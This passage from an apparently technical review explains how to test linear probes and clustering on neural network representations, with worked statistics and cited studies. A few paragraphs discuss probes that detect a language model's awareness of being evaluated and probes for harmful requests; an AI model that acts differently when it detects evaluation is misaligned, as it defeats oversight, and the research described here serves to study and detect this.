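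Image models also provide less direct evidence. A masked autoencoder learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures, without class labels. *Contrastive Tuning* (2023) ran k-means on the representations of three such models to sort dogs into 15 breeds, and the clusters matched the breeds with an accuracy of only 16% to 19%. The largest model's clusters reflected backgrounds and colours more than breeds. Yet *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) reports that a linear probe on one of these models reached 75.8% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The two tests use different sets of labels, so their scores can't be compared directly, but together they suggest that classes can be separable without forming clusters.

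### Probes and clusters across the layers of a network

Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, compared linear separability with clustering in two image classifiers, ResNet152 and a vision transformer, which processes images much as language models process text. Doimo trained linear probes on five sixths of a set of 90,000 ImageNet photographs from 300 classes and tested the probes on the rest.

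Doimo found clusters by looking for peaks in the density of the points, which doesn't require choosing the number of clusters or assuming that they are round. Doimo then used the adjusted Rand index (ARI) to measure how well the peaks matched the 300 classes and, separately, a simpler division into animals and objects.

In ResNet152, probe accuracy for the 300 classes rose almost steadily through the network, while the ARI stayed near 0 until the last few layers:

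| Layer | 30 nearest neighbours in the same class | ARI with the 300 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 20% | 0.02 |
| 148 | 50% | 0.12 |
| 151 | 70% | 0.40 |

Much of the class information was therefore linearly decodable long before the classes formed clusters. The neighbours also began to match before the clusters did. For animals and objects, probe accuracy stopped rising around layer 124, about where the ARI first rose above 0.

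In the vision transformer, clusters began to form earlier relative to the probe results. For animals and objects, the ARI started to rise at block 7 and probe accuracy levelled off around block 11. For the 300 classes, the same changes happened at blocks 13 and 18. But the ARI for animals and objects never rose much above 0.11, partly because many of the photographs were in one large, mixed cluster. Clustering and separability both tend to increase as a classifier processes an image, but neither is a reliable substitute for the other.

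Doimo and colleagues found a similar difference in the language model Llama3-8b on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. They compared fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters, with five-shot prompting, which puts five solved examples in the prompt. The two methods gave similar accuracy, but in the later layers the ARI between clusters and correct answers was about 0.25 after fine-tuning and below 0.05 with five-shot prompting. The researchers explain that a representation can be on the correct side of the boundary even when it is very close to it, so good answers don't require distinct clusters. In the larger Llama3-70b, which was more accurate, both methods produced clusters that matched the answers fairly well.

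The early layers of Llama3-8b clustered by topic instead. With five-shot prompting, the ARI between clusters and the questions' 57 subjects reached 0.82, but without examples it was only about 0.25. The prompts may have contributed to the higher figure. Solved examples in this test usually come from the question's own subject, and if they did here, questions on the same subject shared examples. Still, topic can clearly strongly influence distances, so a researcher who computes a silhouette score for true and false statements on many topics may mostly be measuring how the topics are arranged.

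### Where distances and probes choose different layers

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* trains probes on true and false answers and also computes a distance measure for each layer, so the two can be compared. The measure, a separation ratio, is the distance between the class centres divided by the average spread within the classes, and it is closely related to the silhouette score. In the Gaussian example, the ratio is d/√V, so the silhouette score is about a quarter of the ratio squared.

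The study tested three models on four datasets. In each cell below, the first number is the block where the separation ratio was highest, and the second is the block where the linear probe did best. Llama and Mistral have 32 blocks, and Qwen has 28. Block 0 is the input to the first block.

| Dataset | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 14 / 13 | 0 / 16 | 19 / 19 |
| HaluEval-QA | 32 / 15 | 0 / 18 | 0 / 19 |
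| FEVER | 0 / 17 | 0 / 14 | 0 / 20 |
| Synthetic statements | 12 / 32 | 14 / 18 | 18 / 17 |

The two measures peak within one block of each other in three of the twelve cases. The disagreements on synthetic statements mean little, because several blocks gave nearly perfect probe results. In six cases, the separation ratio peaked at block 0. The vector there depends only on the answer's last token, before the model has processed any context, and the study attributes these peaks to token identity. In its maps of block 0, the classes overlap heavily.

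A researcher who chose the block with the highest ratio would pick the input in half the cases, but the best linear probes were all in blocks 13 to 32, with an AUC between 0.90 and 1.00. The main text emphasises closer agreement between the ratio and the probes, describing a ratio that rises through the early blocks and levels off where the probes do best. That may be a fair description of the later blocks.

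### The case for looking at clusters

Clusters arguably matter in their own right, even if they don't determine what a probe can decode. A linear probe needs labels, and Doimo points out that without them "the method is blind". Density peaks can reveal categories that nobody had thought to label. In ResNet152's output, the arrangement of the peaks reflected relationships between the classes. In Llama3-8b, five-shot prompting produced 77 peaks that formed larger groups, such as one for medicine and biology and another for mathematics, physics and chemistry.

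Distances also matter when an application relies on them. A search system that retrieves a picture's nearest neighbours won't benefit from a distinction that only a trained boundary can find. *Contrastive Tuning* adjusted its largest masked autoencoder to bring related pictures closer together, and k-means accuracy on the dog breeds rose from 18.7% to 94.3%. That improvement matters for clustering even if a probe could already distinguish many of the breeds.

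A feature's share of the variance can also affect later learning. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on their networks' representations, using labels that both the easy and the hard fact helped to predict. When both facts were highly predictive, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one. A feature that accounts for little of the variance may thus be fully decodable but have less influence on a system built on top of the model.

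These are good reasons to study clusters, but they don't support the third step. A researcher who asks whether a model has encoded a particular distinction already has labels for it and can test for a boundary directly. Cluster methods can also miss information that is present locally. Doimo found that clusters in Image GPT, which learns to generate pictures without class labels, had an ARI of essentially 0 with the 300 classes at every layer. Around layer 20, though, 35% of a picture's 30 nearest neighbours belonged to its class, compared with well under 1% by chance.

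## Testing linear separability with probes

A researcher who has labels for a distinction can use a linear probe to look for the boundary itself instead of judging by distances. Fitting a probe takes a few lines of code. It is harder to make sure that a high score comes from the model's representations rather than from the probe, and that a low score isn't just due to too few examples.

### Setting up the test

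As with a UMAP plot, the researcher saves one vector per input without changing the model, but here does so at every layer. Most studies use the last token's vector, because in a model that processes text from left to right, only that vector can depend on the whole input. It helps if every input ends with the same token, such as a full stop. A probe on the input to the first block should then score near chance. If it scores higher, there is probably a mistake in the data, or the classes differ in length and the model adds position information to each token's vector.

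The next step is to split the data into training, validation and test sets. All inputs that share a source, such as a question, document or template, should go in the same set. If a dataset contains five paraphrases of each statement, for example, a random split would spread the paraphrases of most statements across the sets, and the probe could label a test statement correctly just by matching it to a paraphrase from training. *Before the Choice* (2026), which looks for representations of outcomes that a language model has not yet chosen, groups its artificial test worlds into families and scores a probe on families left out of training.

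The researcher then fits a logistic regression to the training set. It gives each input x a probability of belonging to class A,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x − c)))

and finds the weights w and threshold c that minimise

loss = −Σ log(probability of the correct class) + λ|w|²

The second term is a penalty on large weights, known as regularisation. If a boundary separates the training data perfectly, doubling w and c always reduces the first term, so without the penalty the weights would grow forever. The validation set determines λ. (Many programs ask for C instead, which is the inverse of λ, so a small C means a strong penalty.)

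Researchers should also use the validation set to choose the layer, because choosing it by test accuracy inflates the result. Suppose the labels are meaningless, the test set has 100 examples and the model has 32 layers. Each layer's accuracy then varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the layers' errors were independent, the best layer would score about 60% on average. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real bias is smaller, but it is always upward. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this bias with cross-validation, which divides the training data into parts and scores each part with a probe fitted to the others.

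Exact rankings can be fragile even with a clean split. *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models* ranked 16 categories of prompts by how early they become decodable. The rankings from raw and standardised vectors had a correlation of only 0.287. When the researchers scaled every vector to the same length, the correlation fell to 0.101. They therefore describe only broad phases.

Finally, the researcher evaluates the chosen probe once on the test set. Accuracy depends on the threshold, while AUROC (called AUC earlier) depends only on the order of the scores. If three true statements score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the true statement scores higher in five of the six true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

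Researchers should report a probe's accuracy with a confidence interval. An accuracy of 86% has a 95% interval of about ±7 points on 100 independent test examples and about ±2 points on 1,000. If the test inputs come in groups, such as paraphrases of the same statement, researchers should calculate the interval by resampling whole groups, because ten paraphrases provide less evidence than ten separate statements.

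### Why separating the training data proves nothing

A linear probe in D dimensions has D + 1 adjustable numbers, the D weights in w and the threshold c. Requiring w · x − c to equal 1 for every point x in class A and −1 for every point in class B gives one linear equation per point. If there are no more than D + 1 points and they are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane and so on), the equations have a solution for any labels.

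A 1965 theorem by Thomas Cover, one of the main topics of the university lecture chapter *Linear Separability*, gives the number of labellings that a hyperplane can produce for any number of points N:

F(N, D) = 2 [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, D)]

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The proof adds one point at a time. Any linearly separable labelling of the earlier points stays separable with at least one label for the new point. It stays separable with both labels if a hyperplane that separates the earlier points can pass through the new point, because a slight shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a point removes one dimension, so F(N+1, D) = F(N, D) + F(N, D−1).

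For four points on a plane, the formula gives 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the labellings that give one label to one pair of diagonally opposite corners and the other label to the other pair. With D + 1 points or fewer, the formula gives all 2^N labellings. With 2(D + 1) points, it gives exactly half of them.

A hyperplane can split 400 vectors of length 4,096 according to any labels, even ones chosen by tossing a coin. With 8,194 vectors, random labels would be separable half the time. With 10,000, the probability is practically zero, so perfect separation would at least rule out random labels.

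*RAPTOR* (2026), which presents a method for fitting probes, tested how often this happens with real data. The researchers used six datasets with labels such as sarcasm and hate speech, and at each of 28 layers they looked for a boundary with no training errors. They found one in 152 of 168 cases (90.5%). They treat the result as a diagnostic, partly because some of the fits did not fully converge.

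Training scores can also exaggerate differences between layers. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021) trained linear classifiers on an image network's features after each of its four blocks. Training accuracy rose from 85.7% after the first block to 99.8% after the last, while test accuracy rose only from 83.4% to 90.8%. About half of the rise in training accuracy came from a closer fit to the training images.

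### How many examples a probe needs

We can calculate how held-out accuracy depends on the number of training examples for the two Gaussian classes from the previous section, whose means are 4 apart in 1,000 dimensions. The calculation is easiest for a mean-difference probe, which sets w to the average of class A's training vectors minus the average of class B's and puts the threshold halfway between the two averages.

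Suppose there are N training examples, half from each class. Each class average has a variance of 2/N in every direction, so their difference has a variance of 4/N. The probe's w is therefore the true difference, of length d = 4, plus random noise in all D dimensions. The squared length of the noise averages 4D/N, which gives

|w| ≈ √(d² + 4D/N)

The noise in w is unrelated to a new point. On average, a new class A point therefore scores d²/2 above the threshold, and the scores within a class have a standard deviation of |w|. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, then

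held-out accuracy ≈ Φ( (d²/2) / √(d² + 4D/N) )

With 100 examples, the accuracy is Φ(8/√56) = Φ(1.07), or 86%. With 1,000 examples, it is Φ(8/√20) = Φ(1.79), or 96%. As the number of examples grows, it approaches 97.7%, the accuracy of the best linear rule.

Accuracy on the training data follows a different formula. Because w is the difference between the training averages, the centre of each class's training scores is |w|²/2 from the threshold, or |w|/2 standard deviations. If all the points come from a single cloud and are labelled at random, d is 0 and this distance becomes √(D/N) standard deviations.

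| Training examples | Held-out accuracy, real classes | Training accuracy, real classes | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 86% | Almost 100% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 99% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 98% | 62% |

With random labels, held-out accuracy is 50% in every row. With 100 examples or fewer, training accuracy hardly distinguishes real classes from meaningless ones.

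The formula also shows that a probe can miss information when it has too few training examples. The noise in w is as large as the true difference when N = 4D/d², which is 250 examples for 1,000 dimensions and 1,024 for 4,096. With 100 examples in 4,096 dimensions, held-out accuracy on the same two classes would be 72%. A researcher might conclude from this that the model encodes the distinction weakly, although a probe trained on enough examples would be right 97.7% of the time.

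*Before the Choice* gives a real example with vectors of 5,376 numbers. On a control that tested whether the probe was sensitive enough, the score rose from 0.394 with about 218 training examples to 0.621 with 421 and 0.752 with 852. It was still rising, so the smaller training sets clearly gave too low an estimate of what a linear probe could recover.

Repeating the fit with different random seeds doesn't reveal that a probe has too little training data. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained probes on individual tokens and varied the number of tokens per dimension. For a small Qwen model with 896 dimensions, the probe's score stayed near the level expected from noise when there were fewer than 450 tokens per dimension, and reached its full value above 600. The low scores varied little between seeds, so they looked precise. A better check is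 to fit the probe to a quarter, a half and all of the training data, and see whether the held-out score has levelled off.

The mean-difference probe works well here because the noise is equal in all directions. If one uninformative direction had a standard deviation of 50, chance differences along it would dominate w, and accuracy with 1,000 examples would fall from 96% to barely above 50%. Standardising the vectors would fix this. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses a more general correction when measuring accuracy. It multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which also accounts for correlations between dimensions. Estimating that matrix takes a lot of data, so the study first reduces the vectors to 200 PCA components, which may discard the distinction the probe is meant to find.

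### Plotting held-out scores

A researcher can plot each point by its probe score, w · x. This plot often separates the classes much more clearly than a PCA or UMAP map, because the probe is trained to find a direction that separates them. But if the probe was trained on the same points, the plot can show separation even when there is none.

If we randomly label 100 points from a single cloud in 1,000 dimensions, the probe's training scores form two humps with centres 6.3 standard deviations apart. The two humps have a silhouette score of about 0.8, which counts as strong structure by the usual cut-offs. For new points, the humps coincide. With the real classes, the humps are 7.5 standard deviations apart in the training data and 2.1 in new data, so the training plot exaggerates the separation more than threefold.

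A histogram of held-out scores, with one colour per class, avoids the problem. When data are scarce, cross-validation can score every point with a probe that was not trained on it. Each fold's scores should have their own histogram or a common scale, because the probes differ slightly. The histogram can also show details that a single number cannot, such as a small group of inputs far on the wrong side of the decision boundary, which might share a template or a labelling error.

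*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) plotted similar distributions for BERT, using each vector's signed distance from the hyperplane that separated one part of speech from the others. When BERT had to infer a hidden word from its context, the peak became narrower and moved away from the hyperplane in later layers. When the word was visible, the peak moved towards the hyperplane. Both trends appeared whether 80% or only 10% of the data was used for training, so they did not depend on a large training set.

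### Separating the probe's learning from the model's

Testing a probe on held-out data rules out the simplest form of overfitting, but the probe can still learn something the researcher did not intend to measure. Several controls test for this.

The easiest check is to shuffle the training labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. The held-out score should drop to chance. If it doesn't, test data have probably leaked into training or into the choice of settings. Carmichael did this ten times with a probe on GPT-2 and got an average score of 0.014, compared with 0.292 for the real labels.

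Some studies use random directions instead, which is a much weaker control. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested whether probes could distinguish benchmark prompts from real conversations. Random directions gave an AUROC near 0.5 at every layer of six models, while the trained probes reached 0.7 or more. But random directions average 0.5 on any dataset, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.6 into 0.4, and a random direction is equally likely to point either way. Even in the two-Gaussian example, where a boundary separates the classes almost perfectly, a typical random direction scores within about 0.04 of 0.5. The control shows that the trained direction matters, but not whether it reflects awareness of being evaluated or some other difference between benchmarks and conversations.

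Shuffling can miss memorisation when the same items, such as words, appear in both the training and test sets. A probe that predicts parts of speech can do well by memorising that "table" is usually a noun, as long as the representation reveals which word it came from. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control task that gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can only learn these tags by memorising them. They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

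They tested the method on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, with 45 part-of-speech tags. They compared a linear probe with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that can draw curved boundaries:

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

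The large MLP gained 0.1 points on the real task and over 20 on the random one. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Dropout, a common way to prevent overfitting, didn't reliably improve selectivity, but smaller probes and smaller training sets did.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer simply because that layer makes the word easier to identify.

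A version of this control would work for true and false statements. If a dataset contains several statements about each city, the researcher can assign each city a random label and include statements about it in both the training and test sets. High test accuracy would show that the probe can identify cities, so a random split of the real data would be unsafe.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out a weakness in control tasks, which assume that control accuracy depends only on the probe because no model could have encoded random tags. But when the researchers replaced a trained model with a randomly initialised one, control accuracy fell substantially for all three probing methods. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation too, and low selectivity can mean that a model represents word identity clearly rather than that the probe is too powerful. Selectivity is most useful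 for comparing probes on the same representation.

Description-length probing instead measures how much effort it takes to learn the labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures this effort as the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so confident correct predictions need few bits and confident mistakes need many. In one version, the sender transmits a first block of labels without a probe, both sides train the same probe on that block, and the probe's predictions then shorten the message for the next block.

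Encoding 1,000 labels from two equally common classes takes 1,000 bits without a probe. Suppose the first 100 labels take one bit each and are used to train a probe. If the probe predicts the other 900 with 86% confidence and is right 86% of the time, each of those takes 0.58 bits on average, and the total is about 626 bits. If a probe trained on another representation of the same 100 examples reaches 96% for both confidence and accuracy, the total is about 318 bits. Both representations might eventually allow 96%, but the second makes the label easier to learn. Random tags still take many bits to encode, even if a large probe can eventually memorise them. The 2020 paper argues that this removes the need to tune a probe for selectivity.

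### Surface features and other explanations

A probe can also decode a label because the label correlates with something simpler. If the harmful prompts in a dataset are longer than the harmless ones, a probe trained to detect harm may detect length instead. It will still pass every test described so far, because harm and length are also correlated in the held-out data.

One remedy is to try predicting the label from the simple feature alone. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared its probes with classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens. *Knowing Before Saying* used a stronger baseline. It trained a probe to predict whether a language model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed, and compared it with a BERT-based classifier given only the text. The probe did better, which is evidence that the representations contained accessible information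 that was hard for BERT to extract from the text.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used both a baseline and a correction. Di Cicco gave 444 programming tasks to Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and saved the vector for the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything. A logistic regression used these vectors to predict whether the model's first attempt would pass the task's tests. The first attempt passed on 40% of the tasks. Di Cicco used only one attempt per task, so no task was in both the training and test sets. The layer and the regression's penalty were chosen by cross-validation within each training set.

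To correct for prompt length, Di Cicco fitted a straight line that predicted each of the vector's 2,560 numbers from the length, and subtracted the prediction. Di Cicco then ran the same probe on what was left.

| Input to the classifier | Held-out AUC |
|---|---|
| Full vectors | 0.881 |
| Vectors with the linear effect of length removed | 0.842 |
| Prompt length alone | 0.657 |

Three non-linear models that used only length scored no higher than 0.657, so length explains only a small part of the result. Testing on held-out tasks was essential because each training set had about 355 tasks, and a hyperplane in 2,560 dimensions could have separated them however they were labeled.

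The paper gives an interval of ±0.008 for the AUC, but this applies to the average over 50 random splits of the same 444 tasks. For new tasks, a standard approximation based on the 178 passes and 266 failures gives about ±0.03, which still leaves the AUC far from the baseline. More importantly, the probe may be detecting the difficulty of the task rather than the correctness of the coming code, since the tasks ranged from easy to hard and a model usually fails hard ones. Repeating the test within each level of difficulty would help distinguish the two.

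In Carmichael's main experiment, a probe used GPT-2's representation of each token to predict the model's loss, which is high when the model gave the next token a low probability. The probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.514 with the loss. The model's confidence, measured as the highest probability it gave any next token, also predicts loss and can be read from the output without a probe. After Carmichael controlled for confidence and the length of the representation vector, the correlation fell to 0.289 (0.282 at layer 11 with 20 random seeds). Controlling for how evenly the model spread its probabilities over all tokens reduced it further, to 0.211.

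Across 14 models, correcting for confidence removed 60% of the raw correlation on average. The original probes did decode loss from the vectors, but the correction tests the narrower question of whether the vectors contain information about errors that the output doesn't. GPT-2's vectors did, and the direction that carried this information accounted for little of the variance, so a PCA map would probably have hidden it.

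A researcher can correct only for features they think of. Testing the probe on a dataset from a different source can catch some of the others, because accidental correlations often disappear there. Truth probes are the standard cautionary example. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* recounts that Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers in 2023 to tell true statements from false ones, and that Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that such probes failed on simple negations. A probe that detected truth should classify "Paris is not in Italy" as well as it classifies "Paris is in France".

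*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports a similar failure for probes that rate language learners' proficiency from their writing. The researchers think the probes relied on features such as the text's language and topic, which correlated with proficiency only in the training collections.

The most demanding test uses pairs of superficially similar inputs. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) trained probes on three language models to detect harmful requests. When the harmful and harmless requests came from different sources, the probes' AUROC was between 0.996 and 0.999. On the full set of harmful requests paired with similarly worded harmless ones, the same probes scored between 0.590 and 0.690. Much of the near-perfect result must have come from differences between the sources that had little to do with harm.

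Poor transfer between layers is harder to interpret. In *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026), emotion probes sometimes had high accuracy in the early layers but did badly on later ones. The researchers suspect that the early probes relied on cues such as sentence length. That may be right, but an early probe would also fail if the model kept the same information and moved it to a different direction in later layers. Comparing the early probes with a length baseline would test the researchers' explanation more directly.

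### Eleven language models and six scientific topics

*Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) makes one of the broadest claims about linear separability so far. They studied 11 language models with texts on six scientific topics. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Encode Semantics in Low-Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, specifies 12 layers per model. They found that the models' representations of the topics consistently occupied low-dimensional subspaces and were linearly separable. The separation was clearer in deeper layers and when the prompt asked for structured reasoning, even if the rest of the text stayed the same.

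How much the separability means depends on the number of texts and the number of dimensions. For example, suppose a study fits a linear boundary between two topics using a model's full 4,096-dimensional vectors, then checks it on the same texts. Up to 4,097 texts in general position will be separable whatever they are about. With around 9,000, separation by chance is practically impossible. With fewer texts, only a score on held-out texts can support the claim.

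The finding about low dimensions makes the claim easier to support. If two topics are separable within 50 dimensions chosen without using the labels, 200 texts are plenty, because the chance that a hyperplane in 50 dimensions can separate 200 randomly labelled points is less than one in a billion. If the researchers use the labels to choose the dimensions, this argument fails and they need held-out texts again.

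The trend across layers is also hard to attribute to Cover's theorem, since the vectors normally have the same number of dimensions at every layer and the texts don't change. But the trend could arise simply because the last token's vector depends mostly on that token in the earliest layers, so texts that end the same way have nearly identical vectors that no boundary can separate reliably.

Even a perfect held-out score would not show whether the separation reflects meaning or just vocabulary. Scientific topics differ in vocabulary, and word counts predict them well enough to be a serious baseline. *Towards the Improvement of Automated Scientific Document Categorization by Deep Learning* (2017) used a linear classifier on word frequencies as its baseline for predicting a paper's subject category. In *Learning representations of learning representations* (2024), three language models trained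 to represent scientific abstracts did worse than weighted word counts at classifying abstracts by their nearest neighbours. Topics should therefore be linearly separable in any representation that preserves vocabulary. To show that the separation reflects meaning, a study would need texts that use similar words for different topics, or different words for the same one.

The prompt comparison comes closer to this because only the instructions change. But the wording of the instructions can affect the last token's vector even if the model doesn't reason differently. An instruction of the same length that has nothing to do with reasoning would be a useful control.

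Saglam and colleagues also used the models' final-layer vectors to build a filter for malicious requests, which substantially increased how often the models refused them. The filter is an MLP, which can separate classes that no flat boundary divides, so its success shows that the vectors contain useful information about malicious requests but doesn't show that the information is linearly separable.

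## Testing whether ordered classes are encoded in order

Unlike scientific topics, many labels have a natural order, such as disease severity, task difficulty or age group. Cluster scores are especially misleading for these labels. If a model represents severity well, "mild" should lie closer to "moderate" than to "severe". With ordered labels, a point's nearest other group is usually the next level up or down, so placing similar levels close together lowers the silhouette score.

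### Five levels on one axis

Suppose a model encodes five equally common levels of severity along one direction. The levels are centred at 0, 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6, and the points in each level are normally distributed around its centre with a standard deviation of 1.

The best threshold between two adjacent levels is 0.75 standard deviations from each centre and classifies Φ(0.75) = 77% of their points correctly. Between the lowest and highest levels, the best threshold is 3 standard deviations from each centre and classifies Φ(3) = 99.9% correctly.

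Naming the exact level is harder. A point from an end level has to fall on the correct side of one threshold, which happens 77.3% of the time. A point from a middle level has to fall between two thresholds, which happens 2 × 77.3% − 100% = 54.7% of the time. The average accuracy across the five levels is (2 × 77.3% + 3 × 54.7%) / 5 = 64%.

The five centres have a variance of 4.5 and the noise adds 1, so the correlation between a point's position and its true level is √(4.5/5.5) = 0.90.

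The silhouette score is much less favourable. A point at the centre of a level is on average 0.80 away from the other points of its level and 1.56 away from those of an adjacent level, so its silhouette value is (1.56 − 0.80) / 1.56 = 0.49. The value falls to 0 halfway to the next level and is negative beyond that. Averaged over the bell curve, each middle level scores about 0.01, and each end level scores about 0.27 because it has a neighbour on only one side. The overall score is (2 × 0.27 + 3 × 0.01) / 5, or about 0.11, which counts as no structure by the usual cut-offs. If the representation has another 999 directions with the same amount of noise, the score in the full space is below 0.001.

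The silhouette score also does not depend on the order of the levels. If the levels lay along the axis in the order 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, the score would still be 0.11, but the correlation between position and level would drop from 0.90 to 0.27.

### What counts as an ordered encoding

Ordered classes are ordinally separable if they lie in order along one direction, so that thresholds along it divide them. For five levels, this means there are weights w and four increasing thresholds such that w · x is below the first threshold for level 1, between the first and second for level 2, and so on. As with linear separability, researchers allow some errors.

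In a space with many dimensions, a linear probe can find a direction that puts classes in order even if the model hasn't encoded that order. Suppose a model stores the five levels as five tight clusters, all equally far apart. A linear function can give any chosen values to five points in general position if the space has at least four dimensions, so a probe can find a direction that puts the clusters in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as easily as one that puts them in the order 3, 1, 5, 2, 4.

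A scrambled-order control tests for this. The researcher keeps the groups intact, renumbers the levels and fits the probe again. Five levels have 60 possible orders if an order and its reverse count as one, so with an unordered encoding, the true order would have a 1 in 60 chance of giving the best held-out correlation. Three levels have only three orders, which makes the control weak. Shuffling the labels among the inputs, as in the previous section, wouldn't reveal this problem.

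### Probes for ordered labels

The proportional-odds model extends logistic regression to ordered levels. It uses one direction, w, and a separate threshold, c_k, for each step of the scale:

P(level > k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x − c_k)))

Suppose the thresholds are 1, 2.5, 4 and 5.5, and an input has w · x = 3. The probabilities that its level is above 1, 2, 3 and 4 are then 0.88, 0.62, 0.27 and 0.08. Subtracting each from the one before gives the probability of each level, and level 3 is the most likely at 0.35. The model is called the proportional odds model because the odds of being above one threshold are a fixed multiple of the odds of being above the next for every input.

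With vectors of 4,096 numbers and five levels, this probe has 4,100 adjustable numbers. An ordinary classifier with separate weights for every level has 20,485, so it usually needs more examples.

Ridge regression is simpler. It treats the level as a number and minimises

loss = Σ (level − w · x − c)² + λ|w|²

Fitting ridge regression to the level numbers assumes that the levels are equally spaced, whereas the proportional-odds model estimates the spacing from the data. Ridge regression also pulls its predictions towards the middle of the scale. In the five-level example, even with unlimited data, the predictions for level 5 average 4.6. Rounding them to the nearest whole number would identify only 60% of the level 5 points, compared with 77% for well-placed thresholds. This pull doesn't change the order of the predictions, so the researcher can use the validation set to choose better thresholds.

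### Scoring an ordered prediction

Exact accuracy counts a prediction that is one class off the same as one that is several classes off, so researchers also use measures that take the order into account, again on held-out data.

Spearman's rank correlation is the ordinary correlation between the ranks of the levels and the ranks of the probe's scores. It runs from −1 to 1, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that it can capture relationships that keep rising but not in a straight line. Tied levels lower the maximum slightly, so with five equally common levels and no tied probe scores, the maximum is √(1 − 1/25) ≈ 0.98.

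Mean absolute error is the average number of levels by which a prediction is wrong. Quadratic weighted kappa counts an error of two levels four times as heavily as an error of one, and compares the total with chance:

κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² O(i,j) / Σ (i − j)² E(i,j)

Here O(i,j) is the share of all inputs that are at level i and that the probe places at level j. E(i,j) is the share expected if the same predictions were shuffled randomly among the inputs. Kappa is 1 for perfect predictions and around 0 for predictions at chance level.

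The five-level example looks very different depending on the measure:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Silhouette score on the axis | 0.11 |
| Exact accuracy | 64% |
| Predictions within one level of the truth | 98.5% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.38 levels |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.90 |
| Correlation with the true level | 0.90 |

A probe can rank inputs perfectly and still get every level wrong, for example if all its predictions are two levels too high. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) therefore evaluates ranking and numerical prediction separately.

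### Testing for a single direction

The proportional-odds model uses one direction for the whole scale. A researcher can test this assumption by fitting a separate boundary for each threshold (level 1 against 2–5, levels 1–2 against 3–5, and so on) and comparing the directions using cosine similarity.

Sampling noise makes the directions differ even if the assumption is true. For two mean-difference probes trained on separate samples of the same two classes, the cosine is about

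d² / (d² + 4D/N)

where d is the distance between the class centres, D is the number of dimensions and N is the number of examples in each sample. With the Gaussian classes used earlier (d = 4, D = 1,000), the cosine is 0.80 for 1,000 examples and only 0.29 for 100. A useful baseline is therefore the cosine between two probes for the same threshold, each trained on half of the data. The researcher can also check whether the independent boundaries predict held-out levels better than the proportional-odds model does. If they don't, one direction is probably enough.

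Another test is to train a probe on some levels and evaluate it on others. In the five-level example, a probe that learned the axis from levels 1 and 2 alone would score a random level 5 point above a random level 4 point 86% of the time, the same rate as for level 2 over level 1.

This test can fail even if the levels are ordinally separable. Suppose they lie on a semicircle:

| Level | Horizontal position | Vertical position | Score along the direction from level 1 to level 2 |
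|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.00 | −0.29 |
| 2 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

All five levels are in order along the horizontal axis. But a probe trained only on levels 1 and 2 learns a direction that points mostly upwards, and it ranks level 5 below level 4. Poor transfer between levels therefore shows that the encoding is curved, and a probe trained on all the levels can still find the order.

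### Ranking images along an axis

Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, tested how well image encoders represent order. They call an encoder rankable for an attribute, such as age, if some direction in its embedding space puts the pictures in the right order. They tested seven encoders on nine datasets, fitting a linear regression to the training pictures and calculating Spearman's correlation on the test pictures.

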